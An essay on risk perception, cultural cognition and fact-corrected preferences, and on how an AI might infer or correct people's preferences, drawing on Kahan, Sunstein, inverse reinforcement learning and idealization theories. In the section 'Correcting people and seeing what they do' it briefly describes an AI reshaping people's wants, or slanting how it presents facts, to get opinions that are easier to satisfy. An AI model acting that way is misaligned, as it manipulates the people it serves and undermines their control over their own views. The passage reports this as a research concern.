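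In *The Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005), Kahan drew the populist conclusion. He argued that egalitarians want stricter gun laws more because they hate what guns stand for than because they expect the laws to save lives, and that hierarchists want to regulate drug use more to mark drug users as deviant than to protect public health. Scientists may know more about the size of each risk, but in his view they have "no special competence" to say which vision of society the law should express.

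If Kahan is right, better statistics would change few minds about guns. He thinks worldviews shape beliefs about risk rather than the reverse, because it is hard to see why fearing nuclear power would make someone want to share wealth more equally. But critics such as the psychologist Lennart Sjöberg point out that worldviews explain only a small part of the differences in how people perceive risks. Kahan's group also accepts that few factual questions become tied to cultural identity. Americans don't divide along cultural lines over antibiotics, for instance.

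### Skin cream and gun control

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested whether disputes over risk arise because people are bad at handling evidence. They gave 1,111 American adults the results of an imaginary study and asked what it showed. In one version the study was about a new cream for skin rashes:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
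|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Didn't use the cream | 107 | 21 |

The cream looks effective because far more of its users got better than got worse, and because 223 is a bigger number than 107. Both shortcuts give the wrong answer. What matters is the share of each group that improved:

$$\text{cream: } \frac{223}{223+75} \approx 75\% \qquad\qquad \text{no cream: } \frac{107}{107+21} \approx 84\%$$

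People who used the cream were less likely to recover. Other participants saw the same four numbers presented as results from cities with or without a ban on carrying concealed handguns, where crime had gone down or up. The researchers also swapped the column headings for half of each group, so that the cream or the ban helped in one version and did harm in the other.

Fifty-nine percent of people got the problem wrong. In the skin cream version, those who had scored highest on a test of numeracy (skill and care with numbers) did best. About 75 percent of the top tenth were right, and politics made no real difference. In the gun version, only 57 percent of the top tenth were right, and politics mattered a great deal. Numeracy helped liberal Democrats mainly when the data showed that the ban had cut crime, and conservative Republicans mainly when the data showed that crime had risen.

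The researchers' explanation is that people stop thinking when they reach an answer they like. Even highly numerate people tended to accept the shortcut's answer if it was welcome. When it was unwelcome, people looked at the table again, and the numerate ones could find the mistake. Among people who scored seven out of nine on the numeracy test, those whose side the data supported were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than those whose side the data contradicted. The gap was 25 points among people who scored three.

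Kahan and colleagues argue that it makes sense for each person to believe what their friends believe. A voter who is wrong about gun control suffers almost nothing for it, because one vote changes no law. But a voter who disagrees with all their friends about guns may lose some of those friends. When everyone reasons like this, the country has trouble agreeing on facts that both sides need.

The evidence that numeracy makes the bias worse is weak. In the original data, the 20-point difference between the two gaps had a margin of error of 16 points. Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman (2017) found that people read the data to suit their politics, but did not find that more numerate people did so more. Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) failed to confirm the numeracy effect in a preregistered replication. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically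 motivated reasoning in a large sample of Americans.

The design is also hard to interpret because a person who has seen good evidence that gun bans work has some reason to recheck a table that suggests the opposite, whatever group they belong to. That could explain the extra checking without party loyalty, but it doesn't excuse the wrong answers, since participants only had to say what the table showed. The safest conclusion is that people tend to misread political data in their own side's favour, and that being good with numbers doesn't reliably prevent it. This is a problem for technocrats, because their experts are numerate people with politics of their own, and equally for populists, because some of what the public reports as a judgment about danger is a wish to stay on good terms with the neighbours.

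### "Values" or "blunders"?

Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) applied the theory to Sunstein in *Fear of Democracy*, a review of his *Laws of Fear* that the Harvard Law Review published in 2006. They complained that Sunstein had catalogued every source of public fear except culture. They argued that the fears he calls irrational express people's values, so handing decisions to experts not only protects the law from factual errors but also "systematically detaches law from popular understandings of the ideal society". They added that their theory, unlike Sunstein's, explains why experts disagree with one another.

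Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, replied that cultural cognition is one more product of bounded rationality, the limits on people's time, knowledge and reasoning. He thought most cultural differences over risk come from two familiar mechanisms: people pick up beliefs from those around them, and they let their moral and political commitments influence how they see the facts. He still held that governments should respond to people's values but not their errors. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that worldviews pervade experts' assessments as well as the public's, and that a commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing what the public perceives.

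Sunstein has the stronger argument about beliefs. Suppose an egalitarian thinks a deep store for nuclear waste will leak, and an individualist thinks it won't. Both may have formed their opinions out of loyalty to a way of life, but that loyalty doesn't affect whether the store will leak. A belief doesn't become a value just because a value caused it. If the store is in fact safe, a government that acted on the egalitarian's belief out of respect would spend money to prevent a leak that was never going to happen.

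But the egalitarian may also object that it is wrong for companies to leave their waste to people who aren't born yet. Under Sunstein's own principle, democracies should respond to that second objection. However, the egalitarian may express both objections by saying "it isn't safe", which makes them hard to tell apart.

Calling both kinds of error bounded rationality also hides a difference in how people may respond to correction. A man who overrates the danger of botulism because he has never seen the figures will probably be grateful to whoever shows him. But if he overrates the danger of nuclear waste because everyone he respects does, he may reject equally good evidence. Officials can still say that he is wrong, but they have less basis for claiming to do what he would ask for after reading the reports, because he might read them all and keep his view.

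### Which public?

The public does not have one opinion about a risk, though populists tend to argue as if it did. Suppose half of a state's residents think a nuclear waste store would kill 200 people over a century, and the other half think it would kill nobody. An AI that averaged their estimates would plan for 100 deaths, a figure that no resident believes.

Voting avoids that absurdity but can produce another. Suppose three equally large groups rank three hazards for next year's budget:

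| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Factory emissions | Forest fires | Lead pipes |
| B | Lead pipes | Factory emissions | Forest fires |
| C | Forest fires | Lead pipes | Factory emissions |

Two thirds of voters (A and B) would put factory emissions ahead of forest fires, two thirds (A and C) would put forest fires ahead of lead pipes, and two thirds (B and C) would put lead pipes ahead of factory emissions. The majority's ranking is therefore circular, a problem the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. No voter in the example is confused, yet whoever decides which pair to vote on first can determine the winner. Real opinions won't always form a cycle like this, but an AI that turned thousands of comments into one public ranking would sometimes determine the result by how it counted them.

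A divided public weakens the four arguments to different degrees. The argument from local knowledge is almost unaffected, because officials can check a report about sheep or a flooding creek no matter who sends it. The argument from the right to decide still supports holding a vote, but a vote between hostile camps shows only which camp is larger, and the larger camp may have misjudged the danger.

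Public division weakens the argument from trust more. Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman found in 2011 that people were much more likely to accept a scientist with excellent credentials as an expert if he took the position that their own cultural group favoured. An agency that follows one group's fears to earn its trust may therefore lose the other group's trust. And if risk judgments express values, an agency can't express both groups' values in one regulation.

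### The liberal worry

Kahan saw that this last problem counts against his own side. Liberals in the philosophical sense think that the state should not favor one citizen's vision of a good life over another's. If some people support drug laws or gun laws to put another group in its place, a government that follows public opinion lets them use the law to do it. Kahan wrote that it might be inappropriate to follow popular perceptions of risk because they are sometimes unjust, whether or not they are irrational.

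Kahan then offered a defence of Sunstein's programme that Sunstein hadn't made. Cost-benefit analysis is dull, so officials who use it to discuss guns or pollution in terms of dollars and deaths can reach a decision without declaring that one group's way of life has won, which may avoid conflict. Kahan and colleagues suggested in their review that this could be the best argument for the programme. In his own essay, Kahan joked that it might be Sunstein's secret ambition, and said he was "very uncertain and ambivalent" about whether democracies have a better option.

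This defence is odd because it works only as long as people don't notice what the analysis is doing, and many would notice. Someone who thinks that clean air shouldn't depend on what people are willing to pay for it will regard cost-benefit analysis as the individualists' worldview expressed in numbers, and Anderson's objection to treating citizens as consumers gives them a respectable reason to do so. Kahan himself became more sceptical, arguing in *The Cognitively Illiberal State* (2007) that neutral language doesn't stop people from seeing the facts through their values and leaves each side suspecting the other of hiding its real motives.

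A more open approach is to look at the reasons for a law instead of the language officials use. The liberal philosopher John Rawls held that citizens should justify the most basic laws to one another with reasons that people of different outlooks could accept. Applied to risk, this standard would allow a smoking ban that many people support because they find smoking vulgar, provided that the smoke also makes bystanders ill. The people who lost the vote can then recognise good evidence of harm as a reason for the ban, even if they would have weighed it differently.

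This test lets policy consider more than the number of deaths. Nearly everyone, hierarchical or egalitarian, objects when a company buries poison next to their home without asking. A state's AI could give weight to that objection when ranking hazards, as long as it did so for a conservative ranching town as well as a liberal suburb. It would have no such reason to give weight to either community's opinion of the other's residents.

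## Can mistakes about risk be separated from values?

Sunstein argues that democratic governments should respond to people's values and not to their "blunders". An AI applying this principle would give weight to a town's anger about buried poison, but not to its exaggerated idea of how many people the poison will kill. Few people would object to the principle, but it is hard to apply because voters' opinions mix values with blunders.

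People express their views to the government as demands to ban one thing or clean up another, as the philosophers Andreas Christiansen and Bjørn Hallsson pointed out in 2017. A demand combines a belief about the facts with a judgment about how much those facts matter. Any demand can fit any factual belief if the values behind it are unusual enough, so a government can't tell from the demand alone that someone has made a mistake. Christiansen and Hallsson therefore take the principle to require that democracies respond to fact-corrected preferences.

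They like this ideal but doubt that anyone can fully achieve it. It is often clear that a man wouldn't want a particular ban if he knew the facts, but much less clear what he would want instead. If the government follows his stated view, it acts on his error, but if it ignores that view, it also disregards whatever values were mixed in with the error. Christiansen and Hallsson call this the responsiveness dilemma.

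Sunstein's solution is cost-benefit analysis, which combines scientists' estimates of risk with what people will pay for safety. Christiansen and Hallsson reply that the biases that distort people's estimates of risk probably distort how much they will pay too. Some people also answer willingness-to-pay surveys with zero or an absurd sum, or refuse to answer, because they object to putting a price on what the survey asks about. Analysts usually discard these responses, so the price they calculate for clean water, for example, leaves out the views of people who think it shouldn't have one.

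### Two residents and a factory

Suppose a factory would be worth 10 units of benefit to each of two residents, and both want to ban it. They disagree about how likely an accident is and about how bad it would be:

| | First resident | Second resident |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accident, as they see it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| How bad an accident would be | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| Expected loss | 20 | 20 |
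| Expected loss if the true chance is 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Fact-corrected preference | Allow it | Ban it |

Each resident expects to lose 20 units and gain 10, so each votes for the ban. If engineers then show that the true chance is 1 in 10,000, the first resident should change her mind, but the second should not, because the second already had the odds right.

An AI that saw only their votes couldn't tell them apart, and watching them for longer might not help. If the factory went ahead and someone offered a device that halved the chance of an accident, each would give up as much as 10 units for it. An AI that assumed everyone knows the true odds would do worse than remain unsure. It would work out that the first resident minds an accident 100 times as much as she really does:

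$$\frac{20}{1/10{,}000} = 200{,}000$$

It would then defend the ban on her behalf, as an expression of her values.

In practice, the engineers may not know the chance so exactly. If the evidence allows anything from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the first resident is pessimistic but not mistaken, and her fact-corrected loss could be from 0.2 to 20. Christiansen and Hallsson note that Sunstein's principle gives no guidance when people hold different beliefs, none of which is clearly false.

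The second resident's 200,000 may also depend partly on a factual belief. He might think an accident would kill 20 people and count each death as 10,000 units, or think it would kill 2,000 and count each as 100. If he has the death toll wrong, he needs correcting too. Fear of nuclear power mixes values and factual beliefs in the same way, since many people who dreaded a disaster also imagined one far deadlier than official studies estimated.

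### Why behaviour doesn't settle it

Computer scientists met the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning, a method for building machines that learn what people want by watching them. Most versions assume that people pursue their goals competently, apart from random slips. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an AI could learn about a person's preferences if it didn't know how rational the person was.

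They split a person into two parts. The reward function records how much the person wants each outcome. The planner is whatever turns those wants into actions, including any false beliefs, biases and forgetfulness. The AI has to work back from the actions to both parts. To make its task as easy as possible, they let it know in advance what the person would do in every situation. Their argument then runs as follows:

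1. Take any set of wants. Some planner ignores those wants and produces the person's actions anyway, so the actions alone rule out no wants at all.
2. The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the explanation.
3. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the actions. None can therefore be much shorter than a bare description of what the person does.
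4. Some absurd explanations are hardly longer than that description. In one, the person wants nothing and just behaves this way. In another, the person wants at each moment to do exactly what they are doing, and is perfectly rational.
5. Any sensible explanation also has a mirror image. Reverse everything the person wants, make the planner pursue the reverse of whatever it is given, and the actions stay the same. The mirror image is about as simple as the original.

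By this standard, the first resident might be a woman who wants an accident but is very bad at causing one. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones, so a machine that chose the simplest explanation would reject them. A sensible explanation would have to specify how strong each bias is, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The results on simplicity assume a "reasonable" programming language, because someone could design a language in which any favoured explanation is short.

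People work out what others want all the time, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation, such as that hardly anyone wants an accident. An AI could borrow these assumptions and dismiss the absurd explanations, but it still couldn't choose between the two residents in the table, because both are ordinary people.

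### What better models can recover

Before this result, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) had described a program that inferred preferences, false beliefs and biases together. Its input was the path a figure took around a small map with several places to eat. In one test the figure ended up at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once, and a standard method would infer that it preferred doughnuts. The program allowed for weakness of will and assigned a 59 percent probability to the figure preferring the café. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54 percent also thought the figure preferred the café.

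More explanations fitted once the program could no longer assume that the figure knew the map. A long detour that ended at the café might be an attempt to avoid the doughnuts, or the figure might have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. The program weighed such explanations with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{explanation} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{explanation}) \times P(\text{explanation})$$

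The last term is the probability the program assigns to an explanation before it sees any votes. Exaggerating the odds of an accident and being extremely averse to accidents make a person equally likely to vote for the factory ban. So an AI that starts out treating exaggeration as three times as common as extreme aversion will still do so after the vote, and after any number of similar votes.

Economists face a version of this problem. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For a person who faces 10 possible situations with two options in each, they count 10 numbers that can be learned from behaviour, but a full account of the person's wants, beliefs and patience needs 211. Researchers have to fill the gap with assumptions. A common one is that people's beliefs match the true odds, which an AI can't assume about the first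 resident.

Sometimes researchers can assume they know what people want and infer their beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust cite a study that inferred what professional tennis players believe about where to aim a serve, on the safe assumption that they want to win. Researchers can't make a similar assumption about a town deciding on a factory. The survey also describes a proof that an observer can work out what someone wants by watching them in two environments that work differently enough. That won't help if the person makes the same error in both. If the first resident moves to a town where the true chance is 1 in 1,000 and again believes it is 100 times higher, she will still vote like someone who knows the odds and minds accidents 100 times as much.

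Some results are more hopeful. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) considers how people weigh one kind of mistake against another, as when a mayor must risk either ordering a needless evacuation or failing to evacuate before a flood. It finds that preferences are easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain, even if the people making them are imperfect. *More Than Irrational* (2025) infers distorted beliefs by modelling a person's faulty memory. Both methods still rely on assumptions. The 2025 model, for instance, assumes that the person knows how the problem works, so it covers someone who has forgotten what they saw but not someone who was always wrong about the odds.

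Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, proved a sharper limit and found a partial way around it. They consider a hypothetical user who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates and learns from the results. If the user notices only half of all successes, an option that works 80 percent of the time will look as if it works 40 percent of the time. The user will then behave exactly like an unbiased person whose option really works 40 percent of the time, so an AI that sees only the choices can only guess whether the user is biased.

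The AI can get around this by intervening to make one option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user will abandon the option, while a user who trusts it and has strong confirmation bias will explain away the failures and keep choosing it. A long enough run of failures can distinguish the two users with any desired reliability. The test doesn't work on the user who misses half of all successes, because that user sees failures accurately. Even when it works, the AI learns only that the user is biased, not what they would want without the bias. The AI also can't cause crashes to test whether a driver is overconfident, though it can ask the driver.

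### Asking about the facts separately

The most direct remedy is to ask people separately what they believe and what they want. Friedman (2019), in *Priorities for Preventive Action*, did this with 3,000 Americans and 100 life-threatening risks. He showed people two risks at a time and asked which killed more Americans. In other parts of the survey, he asked which was more unfair to its victims, which the federal government had more responsibility to reduce, and which it should spend more on.

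People chose the deadlier risk 72 percent of the time, about as often as the Oregon students in 1978, though the pairs were different. Across all 100 risks, the public's ranking by deaths correlated at 0.82 with the real figures. But beliefs about harm only weakly predicted what people wanted the government to spend money on. In a statistical model of those priorities, perceived harm had a weight of 0.11, compared with 0.41 for unfairness and 0.34 for government responsibility.

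Terrorism is the clearest case. People ranked it third as a spending priority but 51st for deaths, near bicycle accidents and tornadoes. They also considered it more unfair to its victims than anything except child abuse. Someone who looked only at the spending priorities might conclude that Americans greatly overestimate deaths from terrorism, and try to correct a belief that most of them don't hold. Friedman points out that asking how worried people are would also mislead. About half of Americans tell pollsters they worry that terrorists will kill someone in their family, while most also say that an attack is unlikely in the near future.

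This is good evidence that better death statistics would change the public's priorities less than technocrats expect, but it doesn't show that those priorities are free of factual error. Friedman measured how people ranked the risks, and a person can rank them correctly while being wrong about the size of every one. Such errors hardly matter for terrorism, since someone who thought it killed 10,000 Americans a year would still put it far below diabetes, but they matter a great deal for the first resident, whose vote depends on whether the chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

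Friedman also left out beliefs about what each remedy would achieve for its cost, because he saw no way to separate them from the priorities. People may know how many Americans die of something but not what it would cost to prevent those deaths. He also granted that people might call a risk unfair to justify spending they already favour for other reasons.

His results describe the public as a whole, because each person judged only a few random pairs. An AI assistant can question one user directly, but many users will have no figure in mind. Their guesses will depend on how the assistant asks, as the students' guesses did in 1978. Other users may give the answer expected of people on their side.

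### Asking what people would want at other odds

An AI can avoid some of this by supplying the odds itself. It might ask the first resident whether she would still want the ban if the chance of an accident were 1 in 1,000, then 1 in 100, and so on until her answer changes. A person with consistent values should switch at the point where the expected loss equals the benefit:

$$\text{switching point} = \frac{\text{benefit}}{\text{harm}}: \qquad \frac{10}{2{,}000} = \frac{1}{200} \qquad\qquad \frac{10}{200{,}000} = \frac{1}{20{,}000}$$

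The first resident should want a ban only if the chance of an accident is above 1 in 200, and the second if it is above 1 in 20,000. The AI learns how much each of them minds an accident without needing to know how likely either thinks one is. It can then use the engineers' figure to calculate each resident's fact-corrected preference.

The method depends on people accepting the figures they are given. A resident who distrusts the factory may hear "suppose the chance is 1 in 10,000" and answer as if it were 1 in 100, and her mistake will look like a strong value. Probability neglect can also look like a value. If a man wants the ban at 1 in 1,000, at 1 in a million and at 1 in a billion, he may object to the factory on principle, or he may be picturing the accident and ignoring the number. The AI could ask for his reasons, or ask him about a hazard he doesn't dread, using the same odds. If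 he ignores the numbers there as well, he probably has no feel for small probabilities.

Some people have no settled view of a risk for an AI to identify. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), a paper on the human ratings that developers use to train AI, cites work by Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic on preferences that people form when asked about them. A resident who has never thought about odds of 1 in 10,000 may form a view on the spot, and a different one if the AI describes the risk over 30 years instead of one year.

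### Correcting people and seeing what they do

The AI could also tell the residents what the engineers found and see who changes their vote. A major advantage of this approach is that residents correct their own preferences. If the first resident learns that the chance is 1 in 10,000 and withdraws her support for the ban, the AI has good evidence that her vote depended on her estimate of the odds.

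The AI learns less if she doesn't change her mind. She may have had another objection all along, or she may not believe the engineers. The AI can check by asking for her estimate again. If she still says 1 in 100, it has not yet observed her fact-corrected preference. A change of mind doesn't always mean that the facts persuaded her, since people also give in to a confident adviser.

The AI may have its own reason to influence what people want. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that tries to satisfy a person's wants but is slightly unsure what they are. In some cases it can expect to do better, by its own measure, if it first turns the person into someone easier to satisfy. An AI that corrects people's mistakes about risk and is then guided by their new opinions could drift towards presenting the facts in whichever way produces the most convenient opinions.

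### When beliefs and values have the same cause

All these methods work best when a person's factual errors are independent of their values. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), which applies the joint approach to AI systems instead of people, assumes this independence. The assumption is reasonable for lapses of attention but less so for cultural cognition, where the same worldview shapes both the errors and the values.

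Kahan and colleagues predicted in their review of Sunstein that most people would keep their policy positions even if they saw how their commitments had biased their reading of the facts. If so, expressed and fact-corrected preferences would nearly match, and a government could follow public opinion without worrying much about the errors in it. Christiansen and Hallsson think this prediction goes beyond the evidence. They cite experiments by Geoffrey Cohen and colleagues (2007) in which opponents who became less defensive about evidence also moved closer together on policy. In their reply, Kahan and Slovic conceded that they had overstated their position if they seemed to think democracy must respect every culturally grounded perception, however mistaken.

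A preference that no fact could change may also have less claim on a government than it seems to. Christiansen and Hallsson imagine people who oppose limits on a factory's emissions because they think the chemical is harmless. If these people learned that it was making the neighbours seriously ill and still opposed any limit, their only reason would seem to be indifference to the neighbours. Other people might accept that the emissions harm nobody and still want to restrict the factory because they dislike industry. In both cases, correcting the factual mistake doesn't change the preference, but the government still has to decide whether the law should serve it.

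Correcting a person's mistake about risk can also change their values if both have the same cause. For example, a third resident might think the company is reckless. He therefore puts the chance of an accident at 1 in 100, and he would regard an accident as a crime, with a badness of 200,000. At the true odds of 1 in 10,000, with his values unchanged, his expected loss is 20, so he should still want the ban. But he might accept the engineers' figure only if he came to trust the company, and he might then see an accident as a misfortune, with a badness of 50,000. His expected loss would then be 5, and he would vote to let the factory open. An AI that calculated what he would want given the true odds and his current values would keep the ban, while one that persuaded him of the odds and then asked him would lift it.

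## How far should preferences be corrected?

An AI that corrects people's preferences, such as the third resident's, has to decide how much of the person to change. It could stop at replacing their false beliefs, or it could then repair their reasoning about odds, supply the reflection or experience they lack, and finally change their values. With each step, the result depends less on what the person has said and more on what the AI predicts.

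### Four corrections to one fear

Suppose a state is choosing between a nuclear reactor and a gas-fired power station, and a teacher who lives ten miles from the site wants the gas plant. She thinks the reactor has a 1-in-100 chance of a disaster during its working life, and that a disaster would kill 100,000 people. In this invented example, the best evidence puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 and the death toll at 1,000. Pollution from the gas plant would kill about 20 people over the same period, but she has never considered those deaths.

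The first correction gives her the right figures:

$$\text{her beliefs: } \frac{1}{100}\times 100{,}000 = 1{,}000 \text{ deaths} \qquad\qquad \text{the evidence: } \frac{1}{10{,}000}\times 1{,}000 = 0.1 \text{ deaths}$$

If she only wants as few people as possible to die, she should now favour the reactor, which is expected to cause 0.1 deaths, compared with 20 for gas. An AI that acted on this fact-corrected preference would pursue the goal she had all along.

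The second correction concerns how she uses the figures. She might accept that the chance is 1 in 10,000 and still feel as she did about 1 in 100. An AI that corrected only false beliefs would leave this probability neglect alone, but the teacher might well want help with it. If the AI pointed out that she would pay no more to remove the larger risk than the smaller one, she would probably agree that she had made a mistake.

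The AI has to be careful here not to treat a value as bad arithmetic. The teacher may multiply perfectly well and still mind a death in a disaster more than a death from dirty air. To prefer gas for this reason alone, she would have to mind it more than 200 times as much:

$$\frac{20}{0.1} = 200$$

That premium is far higher than those people put on dreaded deaths in surveys, so the AI has good reason to ask her again. But if she stands by it, more data about reactors won't prove her wrong.

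The third correction adds reflection and experience. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, points out that an attitude learned in one situation can spread to others that resemble it. Someone might resent a stranger whose accent resembles a bad teacher's, without ever realising why. The teacher in our example might fear reactors because of films about nuclear war she saw as a child, and her fear might fade if she noticed the connection.

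Experience is harder to supply fairly. The teacher could tour a well-run plant or spend a week with a family displaced by the 2011 Fukushima accident, and the two visits would probably move her opinion in opposite directions. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people partly form their preferences by acting on them. After a difficult choice, for example, people often think better of what they chose and worse of what they rejected. An AI that arranged the plant tour would therefore be helping to create the teacher's opinion rather than just uncovering it.

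Now suppose that she has made both visits, accepts every figure and still wants gas. She says she would rather accept 20 scattered deaths than a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that kills 1,000 people and leaves her county empty for decades. Only the fourth correction, to her values, could now lead her to choose the reactor. An AI could argue with her, for instance by describing the people who would die from air pollution, but it would be guessing if it assumed that enough thought would change her mind. Theories of corrected preferences differ most over dread like hers, which persists despite accurate information.

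### What would you want if you knew enough?

In an earlier essay, *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences from their true ones. Manifest preferences show in behaviour and may rest on false beliefs, careless logic or strong emotions that hinder rational choice. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a suitable state of mind. For example, a man with pneumonia may ask for a useless drug, but his true preference is for the drug that works. Harsanyi thought morality should count only true preferences.

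Harsanyi lists strong emotion among the things that distort choice, but he meant emotion that hinders someone at the moment of choosing, which need not include dread. If the teacher panicked after a television report, her panic would not count, but the view she holds calmly a month later would. He also held that the final test of what is good for a person must be that person's own wants, a principle he called preference autonomy. His later paper applies it even to drug addicts. If an addict weighs the facts carefully and concludes that he is better off with the drug, we have to accept that as his informed preference. Harsanyi also recalls that Freud, dying in great pain, refused strong painkillers because he wanted to think clearly.

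So Harsanyi would make the first three corrections and mostly stop before the fourth. He did exclude sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even when they were someone's true preferences, because goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help them hurt another. He also refused to count "spurious" preferences, such as a compulsion to wash one's hands all day, or an opinion that people have talked themselves into because it is fashionable. Fashionable opinions could matter a great deal for nuclear power, since many people think what their friends think about it. But an AI would struggle to tell such an opinion from a sincere one, and the teacher herself might not know which kind she holds.

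The philosopher Peter Railton added an adviser to this account in 1986. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves a glass of milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. Railton imagines a second Lonnie who knows everything about the first one's body and situation and reasons without error. This adviser would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

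Railton's theory can take account of a fear that the adviser doesn't share, because the adviser advises the actual person rather than choosing for himself. A fully informed version of the teacher might be happy to live next door to the reactor. But she would also know that the actual teacher would lie awake every night if the state built it, so she might advise her to move further away. Whether the teacher's fear is reason enough not to build the reactor depends on how much her distress counts against the 20 deaths.

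Harsanyi excluded antisocial preferences altogether. A more common remedy is to give people rights that protect them from what others want. Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, thinks both responses are premature. If a preference seems "dirty", he thinks we should first see whether we can launder it, and that we hesitate only because we know so little about the reasons behind people's rankings. Suppose one of the teacher's neighbours opposes the reactor because he worries about the groundwater, and also because he would enjoy seeing the engineers lose their jobs. An AI that recorded only his vote would have to count all of it or none, but if it knew his reasons, it could disregard the spite and keep the worry. The teacher's dread would still count, since she wishes nobody harm.

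### Three objections to the ideal self

It isn't clear that anyone could be as well informed as these theories require. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) recalls an objection that he, Connie Rosati and others had raised in the 1980s and 1990s. To compare all the lives open to her, a person would need to know what each is like from the inside, but some experiences rule out others. Someone who has been kissed many times can't find out what a first kiss would be like for someone who never has been. Similarly, if the teacher's adviser had lived through an evacuation, she might no longer be able to imagine living beside a reactor without thinking about it.

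Letting the adviser live each life in turn and forget it before the next doesn't remove the difficulty, because she would still have to remember all of them at the end to compare them. This is a serious problem for a theory of what is best in a whole life. It matters much less for the smaller corrections, because the teacher doesn't have to live another life to learn that the chance of a disaster is 1 in 10,000.

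Rosati also asked why anyone should accept the ideal self's verdict, since knowledge changes people. An adviser who knew what thousands of possible lives were like might have a different temperament and different loyalties from the teacher. The adviser might care little about the loss of one county because she has seen so many places disappear.

Railton wanted to avoid this, and said that an account of a person's good should not be "intolerably alienating". Sobel defends him with ordinary cases. A child who refuses a new food may love it after a taste, and travellers ask local people where to eat without feeling that the advice threatens who they are. This is a good reply when the person would recognise the benefit once they had it. It is less convincing for the teacher's dread, because she might live beside the reactor for 40 years, suffer no harm and still think the state was wrong to take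 the risk.

Harsanyi's theory leaves people some room of their own here. He gave a positive value, $V$, to having a free choice at all. If the best option has an outcome worth $W_1$ and another has an outcome worth $W_2$, a person may permissibly take the second as long as

$$W_2 + V \geq W_1$$

Under this standard, the teacher may move house to get away from the reactor even if the move makes her somewhat worse off. The standard gives less support to her preference about the power station, because following that preference would also lead to other people's deaths.

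David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) questions whether theories that base value on our desires should idealize those desires at all. He notes that we change a watch's battery because the watch is supposed to match a time that doesn't depend on it. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be no reason to repair it. Enoch thinks that, in the same way, we have a reason to improve our desires if they only help us detect what is good, but then they aren't what makes things good. If they do make things good, we have no evident reason to prefer improved desires to the ones we have. Theorists who idealize anyway seem to be adjusting their theory to fit the answers they already believe.

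Sobel replies that a desire formed in ignorance isn't really a desire for the thing itself. A woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they would make each other miserable, wants a marriage she couldn't have with him. He compares correcting such desires to a careful ice cream tasting, in which people rinse their mouths between flavours and try them in a different order each time. The organisers only need to make sure that each person is responding to the actual taste, so they don't need to know beforehand which flavour should win.

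Enoch wrote a further reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, and the dispute continues. But if Sobel is right, his argument also limits how far correction should go. It supports giving the teacher an accurate picture of the reactor and the gas plant, including what life beside each would be like. Her dread would still count, because the argument doesn't support making her calmer, more impartial or less attached to her county. She would learn nothing about power stations from any of those changes.

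### An ideal self for everyone at once

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) contains the most ambitious proposal for correcting preferences. Yudkowsky was trying to decide what goal to give an AI far more capable than any human. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly believes the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would not help him. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for what Fred would ask for if he knew better. He proposed that a superintelligent AI should work out the volition of all humanity and act where people's volitions agree.

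The extrapolation goes well beyond facts, to what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. For example, Fred might want to kill Steve and sincerely say that he is protecting others. The AI would see that Fred actually hates Steve, believes hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by the plan if the hatred faded. It would conclude that Fred's volition doesn't include the murder. This is the fourth correction, but the AI makes it by appealing to another of Fred's own values.

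Yudkowsky named three ways an extrapolation can become unreliable. Spread means the person could end up wanting several different things. Muddle means their wishes contradict each other, as when the teacher refuses to discuss the gas figures but would be outraged to learn that the plant's fumes had killed her neighbour. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now, ranging from results they would readily agree with to results they couldn't understand at all.

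Dread that persists after people learn the facts would count in this scheme, but its weight would depend on other people's preferences too. Yudkowsky wanted the strength and clarity of preferences to matter as well as the number of people who hold them, so a mild and muddled preference held by 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 percent. The teacher's side could therefore lose if most people's aversion to reactors turned out to be vague and contradictory, even though she has thought her own view through.

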